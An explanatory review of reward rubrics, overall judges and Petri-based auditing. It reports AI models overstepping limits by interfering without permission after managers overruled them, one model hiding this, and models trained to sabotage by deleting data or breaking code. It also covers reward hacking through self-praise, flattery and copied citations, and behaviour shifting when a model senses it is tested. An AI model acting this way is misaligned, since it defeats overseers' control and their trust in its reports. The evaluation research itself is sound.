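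The team had in mind faults such as self-praise, where an answer says that the advice that follows is the most relevant. Other researchers had seen judges accept such claims. A rubric written for one question is unlikely to cover self-praise, but comparing the answer with an earlier one can reveal it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns are win rates and the last is accuracy on hard science questions.

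| Training signal | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| One rating by o3-mini, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubrics by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Rubrics by people, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
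| Rubrics by people, plus OnlineRubrics (previous step as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Adding criteria during training improved all four results over human-written rubrics alone. The gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjustment for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. A fixed set of general criteria did almost as well on the length-adjusted measure.

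Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, and show that

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; G \sum_{k \in I} |w_k|$$

Here $g_U$ is the direction in which the true reward would push the model's parameters, $g_R$ is the direction in which the rubric pushes them, and $I$ is the set of unlisted criteria, with weights $w_k$. $G$ measures how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the maximum possible error but may not lower the actual error. The bound assumes that every listed criterion belongs on the list, so it does not protect against a bad one.

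OnlineRubrics acts on a fault almost as soon as o3-mini spots it, because the new criterion affects the reward in the same step. But o3-mini looks only for differences between the current model's responses and the control's, so if both flatter the user, it finds nothing to turn into a criterion. Even when the responses differ, o3-mini has to recognise the difference as a fault.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a related method to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria based on a web search, and these apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads several of the model's answers to the same prompt. It adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more accurate.

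Without the added criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. This figure covers positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't measure how much the penalties helped. The method does not need a stronger model to write the criteria. After 1,000 steps, reinforcement learning had added 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. It had added 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote and applied them.

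GPT-4.1 can flag copied text for this kind of penalty only after the model has already produced it in some answers. *RubricArmor* attacks the rubric before training, but finds only the defects its attacker tests for. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL test environment, have also explored an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking.

To limit costs, DR Tulu discards any added criterion on which all the answers to a prompt score the same. This can happen because the bad habit has disappeared or because every answer now shows it. Discarding the criterion does no immediate harm, since the algorithm learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. But if the habit later returns in some answers, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again. A developer also can't use a changing list to measure how common a fault is over time. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this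 problem in their evaluation by scoring progress on a fixed set of human-written rubrics.

### Whether an overall verdict fills the gaps

A judge with no list can penalise any fault, but the training experiments give little support for the idea that it handles unfamiliar ones better. In Rezaei and colleagues' study, the model trained on one overall rating did worse on all nine measures than the model trained on human-written rubrics. Compared with the model trained on rubrics written by o3-mini, it did worse on seven measures, mostly by small margins, tied on one and did better on AlpacaEval. The extra information from people seems to have mattered more than having a list. The comparison isn't exact, because o3-mini gave the overall ratings while the weaker GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics.

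Shao and colleagues trained an early version of their model for 500 steps using the same general grading prompt for every question. Its score on a test of scientific literature reviews rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but its scores on the other three tests fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points, so the average barely changed. Rubrics based on web searches raised the average by 2 points. The tests also use rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics.

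These experiments measure general performance, and a judge that does poorly on that could still be good at catching strange behaviour. The evidence on specific faults is mixed. Judges without a rubric caught the padding and errors that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had rewarded, but the false refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled GPT-4.1, and ChatGPT's users approved of flattery. In these cases, evaluators giving overall verdicts caught faults that made an answer visibly worse but missed faults that made it more persuasive.

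The evidence for trained reward models is less direct. Lee and colleagues' classifier beat a reasoning judge on familiar kinds of data and lost to it on RM-Bench, but unfamiliar data may still contain only familiar faults. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would remove every example of one fault, such as leaking private data, from a reward model's training pairs and then measure whether its score falls when the fault appears.

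### Scores that tell a person what to read

An audit at Anthropic shows how a profile can contain evidence of a fault that its averages hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to conceal the sabotage. Two other versions were not trained to sabotage.

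Anthropic's internal version of Petri then tested all five models. It used about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary report and average scores on many dimensions. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs without knowing how the team had trained each one.

He identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was one, and put the chance below 50% for each of the two harmless models. The automated results alone exposed only the saboteur trained for the most extreme damage. For the other two saboteurs, the summary report left out clear examples of sabotage, and the average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models.

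The judge almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its scores and summaries of individual transcripts, and Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The signal disappeared when the tool averaged scores across thousands of transcripts. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.03, but someone who sorts the transcripts by score will see those ten near the top.

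Even the harmless versions behaved badly more often than Anthropic's released models, which made small differences harder to see. All three saboteurs would have stood out on the averages if compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result also comes from one experienced auditor and five models, and all the saboteurs acted openly some of the time.

The profile had a dimension for sabotage, so sabotage was not an unlisted fault here. Yet one of the most useful scores was for "unprompted bizarre behavior", which doesn't specify the behaviour. Petri's default dimensions include similar catch-alls, such as whether a transcript needs attention for any reason. A catch-all score is a small holistic verdict inside a profile, and it lets the judge record a problem that fits no other dimension.

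### From a strange transcript to a measured failure

Researchers can also search for new faults deliberately. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the team imagined situations in which an agent could do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts. When they found a convincing example, they named the behaviour. To estimate how common it was, they ran the same scenario 20 times for each model and had GPT-5.5 categorise each run.

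The choice of categories mattered. In one scenario, an agent had objected to an experiment at an AI company, and its managers had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. But Gemini hid its interference in 11 runs, while Opus told the team every time. A score for interference alone would have left out the concealment and made the two models look fairly similar.

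Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models. The samples are also small, so by their method for error bars, a model that never shows a behaviour in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

Once a problem has a name, evaluators can measure it and decide how it should affect their reading of other results, as they have with a model's awareness of being tested. Petri's profile includes a score for this awareness, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check that score and the one for scenario realism before the others. A weighted sum can't express this priority, because it adds test awareness to the total as one more fault instead of treating it as a reason to doubt the other scores.

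Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), released three months after Petri, introduced a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model sees them. Anthropic also rewrote existing scenarios to make them more realistic. In tests on Claude models, the two changes together cut spoken signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. For several models, they also lowered the score for taking drastic action without being asked. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the rewritten scenarios made opportunities for such action easier to overlook. A developer who compared results from before and after the changes could mistake the lower score for better behaviour.

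A new measure can also have faults. In March, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied the "realism win rate", which uses a judge's comparisons to measure how hard it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* then reported that judges find a transcript more realistic when it comes second in a pair. The win rates also implied more realism than the same judges' separate ratings did, by 4 to 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 to 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap for Sonnet is at least about as large as the 28-point improvement that Kissane and colleagues measured, though it would matter for their result only if their judge was similarly affected.

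### Noticing, naming and tracking a leak

Suppose again that the coding agent in transcript B copied customers' card numbers into a public folder, and that this happens in 10 of 10,000 runs. The four-row rubric still gives transcript B a score of 0.5. Someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing a leak. If an overall judge penalises leaks heavily enough to put at least one of those 10 runs among its 100 lowest scores, someone who reads those 100 will find it. An overall score is therefore better for noticing this fault than a profile of four narrow criteria, though a profile with a catch-all dimension could also reveal it.

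A low overall score doesn't show what went wrong, because a leak and badly written code can both get 2 out of 10. A person or another model has to read the transcript or the judge's written reasons to find the fault, then decide how broad to make the new criterion. "Puts card numbers in a public folder" is easy to check but would miss an agent that emails them to a stranger. "Exposes personal data" covers both cases but leaves the judge more to interpret.

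Once the fault has been identified, a profile is much better than an overall score for tracking it. The developer can add a fifth row and have a prompted judge rescore the stored transcripts, which would show how common the leaks already were and when they began. If about 3,000 new runs after a repair contained no leaks, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the judge never misses one. An overall score can't provide this count because it also changes with everything else the agent does.

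A developer who relies on a trained reward model would have to collect pairs that include leaks and retrain it. The new model might penalise leaks correctly, but its scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones, since a reward model's scale has no fixed zero. Someone using the rubric can avoid this by reporting the new row separately and leaving the original four unchanged.
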